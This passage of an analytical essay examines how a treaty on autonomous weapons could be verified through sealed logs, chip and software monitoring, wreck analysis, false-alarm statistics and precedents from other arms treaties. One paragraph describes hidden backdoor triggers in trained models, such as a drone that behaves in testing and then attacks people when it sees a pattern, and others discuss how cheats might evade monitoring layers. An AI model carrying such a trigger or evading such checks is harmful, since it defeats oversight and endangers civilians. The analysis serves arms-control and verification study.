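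The boundary may also be less firm than it looks. EJIL: Talk! notes that the adopted definition dropped an earlier phrase requiring the components to be "functionally integrated". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and the nearest weapon may fire, with a different combination each time. Read literally, the definition could temporarily make a program that usually advises an officer part of an autonomous weapon, so nobody could list in advance everything that would need inspecting.

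### Inspections and military secrets

Rules that depend on software seem to require inspectors who can read it, and armies have good reasons to refuse them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict between monitoring and security is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons by agreement. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a violation before it changes the balance of power, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or gain an advantage. If catching cheating requires more access than is safe to give, no deal is possible, even when both sides would be better off without the weapons.

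Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In the most instructive case, Iraq had got rid of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed it. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared full access would expose the regime to American attack. Historians can dispute how much of the obstruction came from security fears and how much from pride or an attempt to bluff Iran, but in either case it was a poor indicator of hidden weapons.

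AI seems likely to worsen the conflict between verification and military secrecy, because an inspector who has read a drone's software could help others copy it or fool it with decoys. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's civilian and military versions look alike and when it is used throughout a state's economy and armed forces, because inspectors then need broad access to learn even a little. Military AI meets both conditions. In a September statement, Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

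Verification conflicts with secrecy more under some rules than others. Showing an inspector that a drone has a working recall command reveals very little. Secrecy also matters less once the enemy has captured the weapon. Ukraine has already read the memory of Russian drones, so Russia would lose little more if a neutral laboratory read it too. The conflict is worst for weapons that nobody has used yet and for targeting software that never leaves a guarded building.

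### Sealed logs, software checks and chip monitoring

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to check compliance without access to code. Each time a weapon attacks, the state records who was responsible, what that person saw and what command they gave. The state keeps the record secret but gives a treaty organisation its cryptographic hash, which would expose any later edit. If an attack is later disputed, the organisation asks for that one record and checks it against the hash.

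Sampling makes this more powerful. If a state logs 1,000 attacks, 20 of which nobody approved, an inspector who opens 100 records at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

A state intending to cheat would not log those 20 attacks, and a hash can't reveal a record that nobody made. If each hash came with a time and a rough location, outside field investigators could compare the list with the strikes they had documented, and they would have reason to ask about any crater with no matching entry. The state could still answer that the other side's interceptor fell there. Even an honest log would record that an officer pressed a key, but not whether the officer had exercised judgement or given what the State of Palestine calls nominal human input.

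In *AI Verification*, a 2021 paper for CSET, Matthew Mittelsteadt describes inspections of the machines themselves. Inspectors would first establish what a system's AI can do, then use technical checks to make sure nobody had altered it afterwards. One check analyses the faint electromagnetic signals a processor gives off while it works, which could indicate a change without anyone opening the software. This design makes sense for a few large, expensive systems that stay the same for years, such as a ship's air defences. It works poorly for cheap drones, because their makers may rewrite the software every few weeks and inspectors can't recertify thousands of drones each time.

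Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical amount of testing the model's answers would reveal. A drone could ignore people in every trial, then attack them after its camera saw a particular pattern. Most armies would not bother, since loading different software after the inspectors have left is much easier.

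The newer proposals mostly concern large AI models in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through protected channels for whistleblowers. The main appeal is redundancy, because a cheat would have to defeat all six. But the scheme is designed for operations with thousands of high-end chips, whereas the V2U has one small Nvidia computer, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. The scheme might eventually apply to targeting software that runs on big commercial clouds, if an army let foreign monitors near its classified servers. The layers that depend on people look more useful for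 military AI, and they would formalise the kind of insider disclosure that revealed Lavender.

In September 2026 a speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability for the GGE as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. This is close to Gubrud and Altmann's log and extends it from the operator to the machine. Delegations kept the word "traceable" in the 3 September draft but gave nobody outside the state a right to see the records, so for now traceability would mainly help an army investigate itself. It could matter more later if outsiders gain a right to request records, because that right would be of little use unless the records had been kept.

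### Waiting for a readable wreck

Without inspections, the best proof of a forbidden weapon is a wreck with readable memory. If each wreck that outsiders recover has a 5% chance of yielding such proof, the chance of getting it from at least one of 60 wrecks is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

| Chance of proof per wreck | 1 wreck | 10 wrecks | 60 wrecks | 300 wrecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
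| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

Outsiders could plausibly recover 60 wrecks of one drone model in Ukraine. In peacetime, a drone that crashes on its own army's range goes back to that army's engineers, and outsiders might recover one stray a year, if any. The left-hand column therefore shows the peacetime case, which covers the years when states develop and stockpile weapons and a treaty would be most useful.

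The calculation also assumes that each wreck has an independent chance of yielding proof, which is too optimistic because the maker decides once, for the whole production run, whether to encrypt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the maker encrypts every drone, leaving no wreck readable, and that otherwise each wreck has a 10% chance of yielding proof. The average is still 5% per wreck, but the chance of success with 60 wrecks falls from 95% to 50%, and 600 wrecks would not improve it.

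States would probably respond to a treaty by encrypting device memory. The memory in Zaporizhzhia may have been readable partly because Russia has signed nothing that would make the contents embarrassing.

### When a test flags a state

Suppose that 200 states have joined a treaty and 20 of them cheat. A test, which might combine inspections with outside monitoring, catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest states. It therefore flags 19 cheats and 18 honest states, so only 51% of the flagged states are cheating.

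| What changes | Share of flagged states that are cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Only 2% of states cheat | 16% |
| The test wrongly flags 1% of honest states | 91% |
| A second test, equally good and with unrelated errors, confirms the first | 91% |
| A second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 67% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few cheats, since even a test that caught every cheat would raise the 51% only to 53%. This favors narrow rules with clear evidence, even if they leave out some bad weapons. A rule against target lists that contain people or civilian objects would probably produce fewer false alarms than a rule requiring "context-appropriate" control, because two inspectors could disagree about what suits a context.

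Whether a false alarm or a missed violation is worse depends on how the parties respond to the test result. A 51% chance of cheating is a good reason to send a polite question but a very poor basis for sanctions. If an accusation led other parties to abandon the treaty, the test's mistakes would harm the 18 honest states.

### How outsiders monitor mines, sarin and centrifuges

Outside groups have monitored other treaties for decades. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of civil society groups, has published *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. Its researchers compare what they find in the field with the yearly reports that the Mine Ban Treaty requires from governments. The treaty also allows formal fact-finding missions, but states seem never to have used them.

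The informal route worked in Yemen. In 2013 journalists and Human Rights Watch reported that a government unit had laid antipersonnel mines north-east of Sanaa two years earlier. That November the Yemeni government acknowledged a violation. The mines were in the ground and could be identified without technical testing. They were also easy to connect to the unit because it had camped there.

Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to military AI, because victims may not know what hit them and attackers deny using them. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared a stockpile, which the treaty's inspectors sampled. When sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, laboratories compared the sarin's impurities with those samples. The match was one reason a joint investigation by the UN and the inspectors' organisation blamed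 the Syrian government that October. Within weeks, Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

Declared samples could help verify an agreement on autonomous weapons because they give investigators something to compare the evidence with. Syria's chemical weapons declaration did this even though it was incomplete and inspectors spent years finding the gaps. A state could similarly deposit a sealed copy of each weapon's software with a neutral laboratory. If investigators found a wreck, the laboratory would report only whether its software matched the deposited copy. The laboratory would need the software itself, not just a hash, because one small update changes a hash completely, whereas experts with both programs could judge how similar they were. The state would have to trust the laboratory with that copy, so the plan would reduce the transparency problem without removing it.

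Chemical weapons inspectors can partly protect a factory's secrets by running their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which reports only the presence of chemicals relevant to the treaty. A test rig for drones could similarly run simulated scenes and report only whether the drone had steered at a person. Both the inspectors and the inspected state would have to trust the rig's design, and the drone's maker could still have hidden a trigger that the test did not set off.

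In the nuclear case, outsiders prompted an inspection. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly described a secret site at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the following February and found an enrichment plant under construction. The group was a declared enemy of the government, and it was right about the site that mattered. Because the agency could inspect the site itself, it didn't have to decide how far to believe the group.

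| | Landmines | Chemical weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the banned feature leave a trace? | Yes, the mine itself | Yes, in soil, debris and blood | Only in memory that survives and is readable |
| Is there a declaration to compare? | Yes, every year | Yes | None in the Geneva text |
| Who can follow up a suspicion? | Other parties, through questions or a mission | An international inspectorate | The suspected state |

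### Where outside analysts would fit

The easiest improvement would be for states to declare, even voluntarily, each autonomous weapon they have fielded and the class of targets it may attack. Outsiders are much better at spotting a missing entry than at proving how software behaves. A maintenance contract, a training course or three similar wrecks can show that a weapon exists and that the state left it off its list. Omissions would often be innocent, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's search for Claude in its own systems suggests.

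Declarations could also backfire if states responded by describing fewer systems as autonomous, or by hiding the tenders that contradicted their lists.

A treaty body could use outside evidence to decide which states to question and which sites to inspect. It would need safeguards, because a government could plant a story to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. A reasonable rule would be to require two independent original sources before an inspection. In the Libyan case, that rule would have allowed the body to question Türkiye about the Kargu-2 but not to inspect, because the whole case for autonomous attacks came from one panel.

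A clean result from outsiders without access would be weak evidence of compliance, because they might catch 30% of cheats instead of 95%. With the same false alarm rate as before, 8% of the states they did not flag would be cheating, compared with 10% of all states before anybody checked. A government that gave up a weapon because its rival seemed to have none would be acting on almost no evidence.

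Analysts cannot verify the human decision by inference either, but for a different reason. Sealed logs, supplier records and captured computers might together show that an officer had a target on screen for 20 seconds before approving it. But a colleague could have spent an hour on the target beforehand, or nobody could have examined it, and an investigator would have to ask the people who were in the room to find out.
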